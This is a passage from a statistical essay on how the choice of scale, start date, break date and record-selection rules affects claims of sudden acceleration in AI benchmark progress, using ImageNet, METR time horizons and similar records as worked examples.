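AlexNet's lead and the Chow test rank the scales in opposite orders. AlexNet is furthest ahead on the reciprocal scale, where the evidence for a break is weakest. The lead depends only on the first three winners, while the Chow test also uses 2013 and 2014. The reciprocal gives most weight to improvements at low error rates, so AlexNet's step looks large compared with 2011's but small compared with GoogLeNet's in 2014. On that scale, the whole record looks more like steady acceleration than a jump, despite AlexNet's large lead.

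The lead also depends on the 2010 winner, NEC-UIUC. Without its entry, the same calculation gives 0.2 years on raw error, 0.7 on log error and 1.5 on the reciprocal. Removing this one team changes the lead more than any change of scale in the table does.

### Reasons for preferring one scale

The simplest argument against the raw scale is that error rates cannot fall below zero. The line through the last three winners falls by 4.85 points a year. It would reach zero about 17 months after the 2014 contest and give an error of −3 percent for 2016. A straight line in log error never reaches zero, because it represents the same proportional cut every year. But this only rules out a straight line on the raw scale as a long-run description, and it could still be a good approximation for three years.

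Log error understates progress when accuracy is near zero. Suppose accuracy on a hard new benchmark goes from 1 percent to 2 and then 4. The error goes from 99 percent to 98 and then 96, so its logarithm falls by only 0.01 and 0.02. Early progress then looks like a flat stretch before a burst. The logit treats accuracies near 0 and 100 percent symmetrically, and on that scale the steps are 0.70 and 0.71. Epoch AI makes a similar assumption in its Capabilities Index, which fits a logistic curve for each benchmark to link a model's general capability to its expected score. For ImageNet, logit and log error give almost the same answer, because the winning error was already well below half in 2010.

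The error floor may also be above zero. If 3 percent of the official ImageNet labels were wrong in ways no system could predict, it would be better to subtract 3 points from the error before taking the log. AlexNet's improvement would then rise from 0.45 to 0.53, and the 2014 improvement from 0.56 to 0.85. Assuming a floor therefore adds more to the later years than to 2012, which favours interpreting 2012 as a lasting change of rate. The effect grows quickly as scores approach the floor, so a small mistake in the assumed floor can make progress appear to accelerate when it didn't.

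A different argument is that equal steps on the scale should be equally hard. AI Impacts preferred the log and the reciprocal for this reason. *More on progress in image recognition* (2017), the blog post behind the correction to the 2017 survey, makes a related case for the log. If error decays exponentially towards zero, progress looks linear on that scale. If computing power also grows steadily, a straight line means that each doubling of compute cuts error by the same proportion. But we can't observe difficulty directly. When log error falls five times as fast after 2011 as before, progress may have sped up, or halving the error may have been easier in those years than the scale assumes.

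The statistical argument is for choosing the scale on which the trend before the break was straight. The equation for a jump or a bend extends the old line past the break date, so an old trend that was really curved will produce a false break. This is good advice for a long record, but it doesn't help to choose a scale for ImageNet, which has only two results before 2012, because two points fit a straight line on any scale.

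Other records can't fill the gap very well. *More on progress in image recognition* plots the negative log of the error for six image benchmarks and finds upward trends in all but perhaps MNIST, some of them clearly linear. Most of those points come from deep learning systems, so they are some evidence that log error is a sensible scale for the years after the change, but little evidence about the years before it.

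### Choosing a scale after seeing the results

An analyst who tries several scales and reports the best one can reach almost any conclusion. If we raise each ImageNet error to the power of about 1.14, the last three results fall exactly on a line, so RSS₂ is zero, F is infinite and p is zero. That exponent would be hard to justify, but even switching among ordinary scales (the raw error, its square root and its log) moves p from 0.04 to 0.37.

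Choosing a different scale can remove a break just as easily. The winning error fell every year, so some increasing function turns the five errors into evenly spaced numbers. One such function sends 28.2 to 5, 25.8 to 4, 16.4 to 3, 11.7 to 2 and 6.7 to 1, and joins the points smoothly. On that scale the rate of progress was constant from 2010 to 2014. The scale is legitimate in that it never ranks a worse system above a better one, but it was built from the data it is supposed to explain.

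The Box–Cox method is a way to choose the scale from the data. It compares how well one straight line fits after different power transforms, with the residuals rescaled to comparable units. For the five winners, the residual sum of squares is 8.5 on the raw scale, 14.6 on the log scale, 70 on the reciprocal scale, and about 7.5 for the best power, which lies between the log and the raw error. The usual rule, which is only rough with five points, excludes the reciprocal but not the raw or log scale. A more serious problem is that the method assumes one line holds throughout, and whether it does is the question we wanted the scale to help us answer.

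AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the same judgement. AI Impacts generally defined the previous rate of progress in each dataset as either linear or exponential. If a trend was flat and then got steeper, it decided whether to call it exponential growth, which has no break, or two periods of linear growth, which have a break between them. AI Impacts was at least open about this choice, and it reported three scales for AlexNet instead of one.

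The best protection against a biased choice of scale is to pick one for a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed results, and to report the others too. For ImageNet, the log scale is the easiest to defend, because error can't go below zero and people care about proportional cuts at low error rates. On that scale, the formal evidence for a break is weak. The raw scale would be right for someone with a good reason to care about the number of misread photographs, perhaps because each one costs the same to fix by hand.

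### Two measures of the same runs

Records from recent years have more points, but the conclusion can still depend on how progress is measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments. Each model made six attempts at each of eight machine-learning research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor per attempt. The model only proposed experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill should have mattered little. The baseline was the best human expert's attempt on each problem.

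Every attempt gives a curve of score against processor hours, from which Jaffe and Sherburn calculate two measures. The performance multiplier is the model's final score, on a scale where a weak starting solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The compute multiplier measures speed, so if the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. They fitted lines to the logarithm of each multiplier against the models' release dates.

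They calculated the Chow F for every release date that left at least three models on each side and kept the largest, rather than fixing the break date in advance. The largest of many F values will often be high by chance, so the ordinary threshold doesn't apply. Instead, they generated 3,000 artificial series by resampling the residuals from a single fitted line, ran the same search on each, and checked how often chance gave an F as large as the real one.

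| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Date of largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

The results for individual models show why the two disagree. From OpenAI's GPT-4 to its GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold, from 0.22 to 0.53, and the compute multiplier rose roughly fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.12. From GPT-5.2 to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30. This is probably because the expert's score rises slowly late in an attempt, so a model with a slightly better final score may have passed the expert many hours earlier.

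The break in the compute multiplier is fairly robust. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by changing how they compared weak models with the expert, dropping models, and forcing the two lines to meet. At least 91 percent of resampled datasets still had a break in every check except the one that left out the two newest models, where 82 percent did. Plotting the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of the release date lowered the largest F to 14.5, with p = 0.003.

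They made the compute multiplier their headline measure partly because forecasting models take compute as an input. When they put their estimate into one such model, the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement is enough for runaway progress, rose from 51 to 88 percent. They describe the calculation as a naive extrapolation. The performance multiplier would have given them no acceleration to extrapolate, though p = 0.12 is weak evidence that its trend was constant, and its F statistic is largest at the same date.

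Choosing between TasteVal's two multipliers is a bigger decision than choosing between raw and log error. Raw and log error can each be calculated from the other, but the compute and performance multipliers measure different things, even though they come from the same attempts. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 both have a compute multiplier of 0.12, but their performance multipliers are 0.53 and 0.37. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar split. Three of its four measures, including the Capabilities Index and the log of the length of task a model can complete, showed a speed-up since 2023, and the fourth did not.

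### Whether general capability has a natural scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that picking the right transform is not enough. A benchmark can usually show that one system is better than another. To say that progress sped up, we also need to know how much better, on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis thinks no measure of general AI capability has such a scale.

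The Capabilities Index uses logistic curves to set the spacing of its scale. On a benchmark of standard steepness, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit and going from 50 to 88 percent as two. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the benchmark data about equally well, explaining 86.8 percent of the variation compared with 86.4 percent for the logistic curve. Epoch AI itself warns that index values are not linear in benchmark accuracy.

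Time horizons are another example. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Lewis finds that this length grows roughly exponentially with the model's plain score on METR's tasks, doubling for about every 6 percentage points. The same results therefore look like steady improvement when measured by score and explosive growth when measured by time horizon. If we treat the time horizon as a direct measure of capability, Anthropic's step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

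Lewis also doubts that the apparent acceleration of 2024 was real. Benchmarks released in 2024 or later separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that newer models were good at. Steady progress would therefore look faster on the newer benchmarks. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration measured by better benchmarks would produce the same pattern. When a reader asked for a test of the explanation, Lewis guessed that the speed-up would remain with a different curve, and that using only benchmarks older than each model would weaken it only mildly.

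One reader thought that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" already agreed. Another pointed out that temperature has the same difficulty, because different thermometers agree exactly only at the points where we force them to. Scientists cope by choosing a concrete outcome and checking which measurements predict it. A third argued that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so linear progress on one is exponential progress on the other. Lewis prefers economic indicators such as revenue, as the least bad option. A commenter who also liked revenue added that, if its trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of world output in about three years.

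These objections matter more for claims about the shape of a whole curve than for claims about a sudden break. Any smooth rescaling of a record keeps a jump a jump. It also multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This reasoning doesn't answer Lewis's argument about 2024, because that argument concerns a yardstick that itself changed around the time of the supposed break.

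However, we can use that property only if we have results close to the break on both sides. The ImageNet winners are about a year apart, so their slopes are averages over long stretches, and comparisons between those averages depend on the scale. The average yearly improvement from 2012 to 2014 was 2 times the improvement from 2010 to 2011 on raw error, 5 times on log error and 13 times on the reciprocal of error.

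## Choosing the start date and the break date

After settling on a scale, an analyst has to choose a start date and a break date. The start date determines which early results define the old rate of progress, and the break date is when the new rate or level begins. People usually choose both after looking at the chart, and either choice can make a break in 2012 appear or disappear.

### How the start date sets the normal rate

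If the ImageNet record starts in 2010, log error fell by 0.09 a year before AlexNet, and AlexNet's fall of 0.45 is five times that. If it starts in 2011, only one result comes before AlexNet, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. On this shorter record 2012 was an ordinary year, because a single line through the four winners from 2011 to 2014 falls by 0.44 a year and AlexNet's error is only 2 percent below it. The largest deviation is the 2013 winner's error, 8 percent above the line.

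The organisers changed the test's categories in 2011, which is a reason to start the record that year. But they changed them again in 2012, and strictly applying the same reasoning would mean starting the record then, with no earlier results for comparison.

The start date matters even for older benchmarks with longer records, because starting just after a burst of progress makes any later burst look exceptional. On MNIST, log error fell by about 0.22 a year from 2010 to 2012. The earlier rate was 0.058 a year measured from 1998, which makes the speedup nearly fourfold, but 0.019 measured from 2003, which makes it more than elevenfold. The difference comes from one large improvement between 1998 and 2003. On the Switchboard speech benchmark, log error fell by about 0.20 a year after May 2015, which is less than twice the rate of 1995–2004 but more than three times the rate of 2000–2004.

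### Why the best-looking date needs a stricter test

The Chow test's thresholds are valid only if we chose the break date before seeing the scores. Suppose instead that we try twenty dates and keep the one with the largest F. If the twenty tests were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one crossed the 5 percent threshold even if there were no break. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

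Testing for a break at an unknown date raises what statisticians call Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who studied tests in which one parameter has meaning only if there is an effect. In the segmented-regression equation, that parameter is the break date, T. When the jump and the change in slope are both zero, the equation gives the same straight line whatever T is, so the usual theory of p-values does not apply.

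Casini and Perron trace the standard remedy to Quandt, who in 1960 proposed calculating the test at every permitted date and keeping the largest value. In 1993 Andrews worked out how large that maximum gets by chance in a long series. Economists call this the **sup-F test**, where "sup" is short for supremum. When one coefficient can change and the test skips break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the data, the 5 percent significance threshold in a long series is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance.

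For the ImageNet record, this calculation can be done exactly. If each line must cover at least two results, the new line can begin only with the 2012 or the 2013 contest. On raw error, F is 282 for a break in 2012 and 0.02 for one in 2013. If the noise is normally distributed, searching these two dates raises the 5 percent threshold for F from 199.5 to about 790, and the p-value for 2012 rises from 0.04 to 0.08. The actual search was wider, because people also picked ImageNet out of many benchmarks, partly for its dramatic 2012 result.

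Bai and Perron extended the method to several breaks. This matters when progress is fast, then slow, then fast again, because a test for one break can miss two breaks if the first and last stretches are alike. Switchboard has this shape, with slow progress between 2000 and 2015. Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and only then estimating how many there are. A maximum of five is usually enough. A record of six results is far too short for this procedure.

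A significant test also doesn't establish when the break happened. According to Casini and Perron, the most common confidence intervals for a break date are too narrow when the break is small. One alternative has more accurate coverage, but its interval can be as long as the whole series.

### Why dates near the ends drop out

When the break date is near either end of a record, one of the two lines has only a few points, so its slope is mostly noise. If we allowed every break date, the largest F would keep growing as the series got longer, and no fixed threshold would work. Analysts therefore exclude a share of the record at each end, often 10 or 15 percent. For five ImageNet results that rule excludes almost nothing, so it is the two-point minimum for each line that limits the possible break dates.

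Excluding dates at each end of a record makes it harder to tell whether progress is speeding up now. On a three-year record, if 10 percent is excluded at each end, the test cannot place a break in the last three and a half months or so.

### A bootstrap on the ImageNet winners

Andrews's thresholds apply to long series. Casini and Perron warn that such tests can give the wrong false positive rate in real samples, especially when the noise is strongly autocorrelated, and they suggest a bootstrap as a possible solution. A bootstrap builds artificial records that have no break but share the real record's length, dates and scatter. It runs the same search on each and counts how often the evidence for a break is at least as strong as in the real data. It needs no table of thresholds, which makes it attractive for tiny samples.

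Below, we apply a wild bootstrap, one of several kinds of bootstrap, to the raw ImageNet error rates. It keeps each residual at its own date and changes only its sign.

1. Fit one line to all five results, as if there had been no break. It falls by 5.7 points a year, and the residuals are −0.98, +2.33, −1.36, −0.35 and +0.36.
2. Calculate F for a break at 2012 and at 2013, and keep the larger value, which is 282.
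3. Give each residual a random sign and add it back to the line. Keeping the first two signs and reversing the last three, for example, gives an artificial record of 28.2, 25.8, 19.1, 12.4 and 6.0 percent.
4. Run the search from step 2 on the artificial record. Its largest F is 232, even though we built it from a single straight line.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial records with an F of at least 282.

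Five results have 32 possible sign patterns. Reversing all five signs leaves F unchanged, so we can list all 16 distinct cases. Only the real pattern gives an F as high as 282, so the p-value is 1/16, or 0.06. With log error, 11 of the 16 cases give an F at least as high as the real pattern does, so the p-value is 0.69.

The figure of 0.06 is also the lowest this test can give, because the real record is always one of the 16 cases. No break in five results could reach the 5 percent threshold, however large it was. A sixth result would lower the minimum to 0.03. Resampling the residuals, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for TasteVal, produces many more artificial records, but for ImageNet they would all be built from the same five numbers. A bootstrap avoids thresholds meant for long series, but it can't make up for having so few results.

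### Contest dates, publication dates and gaps

Segmented regression doesn't require evenly spaced results, so we can enter the actual release dates as decimal years. For log error on ImageNet, this moves the estimated kink from late November to mid-December 2011, which hardly matters. But the typical scatter around the later line grows from 0.09 to 0.15, because the actual dates place the large improvement of 2014 within only nine months.

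We also have to decide which event the date refers to. AlexNet's contest result came out on 13 October 2012, and the team presented its paper at a conference in early December. By contest date, log error fell at 0.47 a year up to AlexNet and at 0.31 a year from there to the 2013 winner. If we use the paper's date for AlexNet but keep contest dates for the other results, the rates become 0.41 and 0.36, and much of the difference disappears. Either kind of date is defensible, but all the results should use the same kind.

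Contest dates also don't show when the work was done. A system that was ready in March would not enter the record until October, so the results of a yearly contest can date a sudden change only to some point in the preceding twelve months.

Atmospheric scientists have the same difficulties even with much more data. Friedrich, Beutner and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Analysis of Time Trends in Atmospheric Ethane*, looked for changes in the trend of ethane, a gas that escapes during the production and transport of natural gas. Their instruments work only under clear skies, so the four measuring stations had readings on 15 to 32 percent of days.

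They did not fill in the missing days, because guessed values could bias the trend. Instead, they multiplied each day's squared residual by 1 if there was a reading and 0 if not, so only real readings counted. The trend was two joined lines plus a repeating seasonal pattern. They tried every break date except those in the first and last 10 percent of the record, and kept the one that fit best.

Their bootstrap resembles the one above, with two changes. Each artificial record has the same gaps as the real one. To preserve the autocorrelation, they also multiplied each residual by a random number similar to the previous day's, instead of giving the residuals independent random signs.

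| Station | Readings | Best break date | 95% interval for the date | p-value for a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungfraujoch, Switzerland | 2,935 | May 2006 | June 2005 to May 2007 | below 0.001 |
| Toronto, Canada | 1,399 | December 2008 | February 2008 to November 2009 | below 0.001 |
| Thule, Greenland | 814 | April 2007 | December 2003 to December 2010 | below 0.001 |
| Lauder, New Zealand | 2,550 | May 2001 | April 1992 to January 2007 | 0.02 |

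Lauder's record has a statistically significant break, but it could lie almost anywhere in the first two-thirds of the series. Even at Jungfraujoch, where nearly 3,000 readings show ethane falling and then clearly rising, the interval for the break date is almost two years wide. An earlier study of the same station used the lowest point of a running average to date the turn. It put the turn at the start of 2009, more than two and a half years later than the date from the best-fitting pair of lines, and gave no interval.

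Two of the method's assumptions suit ethane better than benchmarks. Friedrich and colleagues assume that whether a reading is missing is unrelated to its value. They acknowledge a mild link, since sunlight both allows readings and helps to destroy ethane, but consider it negligible. The link is much stronger for benchmarks, where results often go missing because they were poor. Friedrich and colleagues also require the two lines to meet, because a sudden jump in ethane would be unrealistic, but a jump in a benchmark record is one of the possibilities under test.

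They add that one can't draw meaningful conclusions about what happened during a long gap in the observations. The Switchboard record has such a gap, lasting eleven years.

### The start year in METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon series shows how much a start date can matter in a current record. In January 2026, METR re-estimated many of its figures on a larger set of tasks and published doubling times for three start years (METR, 2026).

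| Series begins | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new figure | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | One steady rate since GPT-2 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | Progress before GPT-4 is no guide to the current rate |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | A faster rate had begun by early 2024 |

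Starting in 2024 is the same as placing a break at the beginning of that year, fitting a separate line on each side and reporting only the later one. It doesn't test whether there was a break, and it leaves fewer models to estimate the rate from. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the series that starts in 2023, but none for the one that starts in 2024.

The choice of start year affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does. The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, while moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortened it by about a third. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If that reduction grew steadily from zero in early 2024, it would add only about four days to the 89-day doubling time.

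The forecasts diverge quickly. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January estimates. From that starting point, the three rates give horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

METR had by then warned on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

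A working week is about 40 hours, which falls between the forecasts from the 2023 and 2024 start dates and is closer to the 2024 one. The new doubling time, about 110 days, also falls between the doubling times from those two start dates. The comparison is loose because the update added much longer tasks, and the January revision had already shown that new tasks can change the measured rate.

### When the trend bent in 2024

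Analysts who agree that METR's series bent in 2024 disagree about the month. Epoch AI places the change in October, with progress 40 percent faster afterwards. Independent analysts who fitted two lines to the logarithm of the time horizons placed it in February or March, or in April when they used the task length that models complete 80 percent of the time.

One analysis removed a fifth of the models at random, thousands of times, and refitted the lines each time. The median break date was in late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May, but 5 percent fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their models. Some of the disagreement with Epoch AI may come from different versions of the data. METR's January revision cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and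 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which is enough to shift an estimated break date.

The month of the break matters because people use it to explain the acceleration. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. An October break fits the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. If the break came in March, models that couldn't reason this way were already improving at the faster rate.

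However, fitting two joined lines can date a change too early. If a record jumps and speeds up at the same moment, the old and new lines cross before that moment, and the fit places the kink near the crossing, as it does on ImageNet. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 points a year after. At those rates, a jump of only 3 points in September 2024 would make the lines cross in April, the month Epoch AI reports for the index's break.

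*Have AI capabilities accelerated* by Epoch AI avoids choosing a month by fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. It finds a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. This assumes that the type of model marks the change. Epoch AI admits that the division is not clean, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same months.

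The index's earlier rate of about 8 points a year also depends on the start date. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to track the change better, but it urges caution about values from before 2023. Without those values, the earlier rate would be based on only the fifteen months before April 2024.

A newer claim of acceleration uses that faster period as its baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic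 using AI to speed up its own development?*

A baseline starting in 2022 would include slower years and probably give a larger ratio. But Infobae notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to an earlier pace. The interval would also be too narrow if the analysts chose October 2025 after seeing the scores but calculated the interval as if the date had been fixed in advance.

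Three of the newest models are unreleased, so they have no release date. Their training ended between July and October 2026. Dating them by the end of training and older models by release would shift the newest points earlier relative to the rest and make recent progress look faster than it was.

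## Deciding which results make up the record

The scale, start date and break date all apply to an existing list of results. The ImageNet list has five entries, one winner per contest. Other selection rules would change some of these entries, and replacing one well-known error figure for AlexNet with another is enough to make the Chow test on raw error no longer significant.

### From published results to a record

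Building a state-of-the-art record takes four steps:

1. Collect the published results on the benchmark.
2. Date each one by contest, publication or release.
3. Drop the results that don't qualify, such as those from systems with extra training data.
4. Go through the rest in date order and keep each result that beats all earlier ones.

The first three ImageNet contests drew 21 teams, and step 4 keeps only three of their error rates: 28.2, 25.8 and 16.4 percent. That step is mechanical, but the others need judgement.

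Step 1 includes deciding whether to count only contest winners or all papers. In ImageNet's object-detection contest, the winner's mean average precision rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues also report a score of 31.4 on the same test photographs for R-CNN, which was published in a paper outside the 2013 contest. If papers count, the 21.3-point rise splits into rises of 8.8 and 12.5 points.

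Step 3 determines which of AlexNet's two error rates enters the record, 16.4 percent with the supplied photographs or 15.3 percent with extra ones. Clarifai, the 2013 winner, also had two, 11.7 percent and 11.2 percent. In 2014 the best entry in the outside-data track had 11.4 percent error, so GoogLeNet's 6.7 percent is the record whether or not entries that used outside data count.

| Rule | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Fall in log error in 2012 | Average yearly fall in log error, 2013–2014 | Chow test p, raw error |
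|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data only | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.042 |
| Any training data | 15.3% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| AlexNet with extra data, the others without | 15.3% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

With any data allowed, AlexNet's improvement is about a quarter larger than the later yearly pace instead of equal to it, which slightly favours a jump. The last row reflects a mistake rather than a rule for choosing results, but an easy one to make. Russakovsky and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe progress at locating objects. They say they compare only systems using the supplied data, but their 2012 figure of 33.5 percent is from AlexNet's extra-data entry, and the correct figure is 34.2 percent. On log error, p is between 0.37 and 0.49 in all three rows.

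Another choice is whether to allow ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Without them, the known MNIST record stops at 0.35 percent error in 2010, and the speed-up after that year disappears. A single network may have beaten 0.35 percent in the next two years, but a list of record-holders would leave it out if an ensemble had done better.

Scores can also come from the developers or from someone who re-runs the systems under the same conditions. The University of Amsterdam's detection score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 32.0 in 2014, but the organisers had enlarged the training set. Retrained on the larger set, the 2013 system scored 26.3, so about two-fifths of the gain came from the added data.

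Some trends select systems by criteria other than beating all earlier results. Sevilla and colleagues chose their 123 milestone systems by hand. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compares several automatic filters for the trend in training costs. Its preferred filter keeps models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, and most alternatives gave similar results. The exception was a filter that kept the models furthest above the long-run compute trend. It set an artificially flat floor that excluded many early models, and it produced a flatter cost trend.

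### The statistics of a running best

The table shows how much better the best of several attempts is expected to be than a typical one, if the attempts are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, above the average | 0 | 1.03σ | 1.54σ | 1.87σ | 2.25σ | 2.51σ | 3.24σ |

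The best score so far would rise over time even if nobody improved. With ten attempts a year drawn from the same normal distribution, the expected best would be 1.54σ above the mean after one year, 1.87σ after two, 2.25σ after five and 2.51σ after ten. This alone tends to make a new benchmark's record rise quickly at first and then slow down.

The errors in a running best are not independent, because an analyst who enters one value a year may count the same lucky result several times before somebody beats it.

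The extra height is real if the attempts differ in quality, but an illusion if they are copies of one system whose scores differ only through measurement error. ImageNet's test was large enough that nearly all the spread between its teams' scores came from real differences in quality.

Luck matters more on small samples. For each of the 1,000 categories, which had about 100 test photographs each, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result from any 2012–2014 entry. These results had an average error of 5.4 percent, lower than GoogLeNet's 6.7 percent, but no single system achieved that score.

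### How growing entry could imitate a jump or a bend

If the average entry improves at a constant rate b, the expected best in year t is

a + b·t + σ·e(n)

where n is the number of attempts that year and e(n) is the figure from the table above. If n rises once from 10 to 100 and stays there, the record gains an extra 0.97σ, which looks like a jump. If n stays at 10 for years and then doubles every year, the extra gains are 0.33σ, 0.29σ, 0.27σ and 0.24σ. That looks like a bend, though it slowly fades.

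The number of teams in ImageNet's image-labelling task changed a lot. The last column below removes the effect of those changes, assuming that teams' log errors have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Contest | Teams | Expected best, above the average | Fall in log error | Fall after allowing for entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 1.59σ | | |
| 2011 | 4 | 1.03σ | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2012 | 6 | 1.27σ | 0.45 | 0.41 |
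| 2013 | 18 | 1.82σ | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 2014 | About 20 | 1.87σ | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Only four teams entered in 2011, which may have made progress before AlexNet look slower than it was. With an adjustment for this, the average yearly fall in error in 2013 and 2014 is about twice the fall in 2011. Without the adjustment, it is five times as large.

This adjustment is rough. Its standard deviation of 0.2 falls between the 0.28 among the 2011 teams and the 0.11 among AlexNet's five rivals in 2012. Entrants also aren't random draws. Xerox, the 2011 winner, had come second the year before and might well have won against a larger field.

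A growing number of entries alone can't explain the whole ImageNet bend of 0.36 a year. With σ at 0.2, the expected best result would have to improve by an extra 1.8σ every year. Starting from 10 attempts, the contest would have needed about 1,400 attempts a year later and several million the year after that. The 2014 contest, the largest of the five, had 123 entries across all its tasks.

### Record theory for improving populations

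Statisticians have studied the same problem in athletics. Krug's *Records in a changing world* starts with the case where nothing improves and every result is an independent draw from the same distribution. The chance that the nth result sets a record is then 1/n, because each of the n results is equally likely to be the best. The winning ImageNet error fell at four contests in a row, and without any improvement the chance of that is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 120. The calculation uses only the order of the results, so it needs no choice of scale. It shows that there was progress, but not what shape the progress had.

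Krug also describes Yang's model of why Olympic records fall so often, in which athletes don't improve but more of them compete. The chance of a record is then the number of new competitors divided by the number of all competitors so far. If the number of new competitors grows by a factor a each time, the chance settles at (a − 1)/a. Yang put the growth between Olympic Games at about 8 percent, which gives a chance of about 7 percent per Games, too low to explain how often records actually fall. Using the ImageNet team counts in this model raises the chance of four records in a row only from 1 in 120 to about 1 in 84.

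Ballerini and Resnick instead assumed that the athletes themselves improve. In their model, the result at time n is

Xₙ = Yₙ + c·n

where the Yₙ are independent draws from a fixed distribution and c is the improvement per period. Here too the chance of a new record settles at a constant above zero. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) reports that a version with normally distributed noise gives a good account of record-breaking temperatures at European and American weather stations.

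Improvement and growing entry can produce identical records. Suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, and call its spread s. Krug gives the long-run chance of a record in a population improving by c a year as 1 − e^(−c/s), which equals Yang's (a − 1)/a when a = e^(c/s). The yearly bests match too, because the best of N Gumbel draws is itself a Gumbel draw, shifted up by s·ln N. A field that grows by a factor e^(c/s) each year therefore has the same distribution of yearly bests as a field of constant size that improves by c a year, and no test on those scores alone could distinguish them. If entry began to grow faster in some year, the record would bend upward and keep rising at the faster rate.

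The same model shows what happens when we fit lines to a running best. The expected record in year n is the trend, c·n, plus

s·ln[(1 − e^(−cn/s)) / (1 − e^(−c/s))]

apart from a constant. This extra term is zero in the first year and then rises to a ceiling. Suppose yearly improvement is slow compared with the noise, with c equal to a fifth of s. From the first year to the fifth, the record rises about 2.6 times as fast as the underlying trend. From the fifth to the tenth it rises about 1.3 times as fast, and later the two rates are nearly equal. A line fitted from the start of a benchmark would therefore overstate the old rate of progress, which could hide a real acceleration.

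With the same values, the long-run chance of a new record is 18 percent a year. Plateaus of several years are normal at that rate, so the flat stretch in object detection after 2010 is weak evidence of stagnation by itself. If c is twice s, the chance of a new record is 86 percent a year and the running best stays close to the yearly results. ImageNet looks more like the second case because it had a new record at every contest.

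An analyst might try to avoid the problem by counting how often records fall, without fitting their values. Such counts are easy to test when there is no underlying improvement, because record events are then independent. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) studies whether that independence survives a linear trend. Independence can also be tested when the spread of results grows over time, and in Krug's simulations of that case it failed, with the number of records varying less than it would for independent events.

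### Re-evaluations that shrank reported gains

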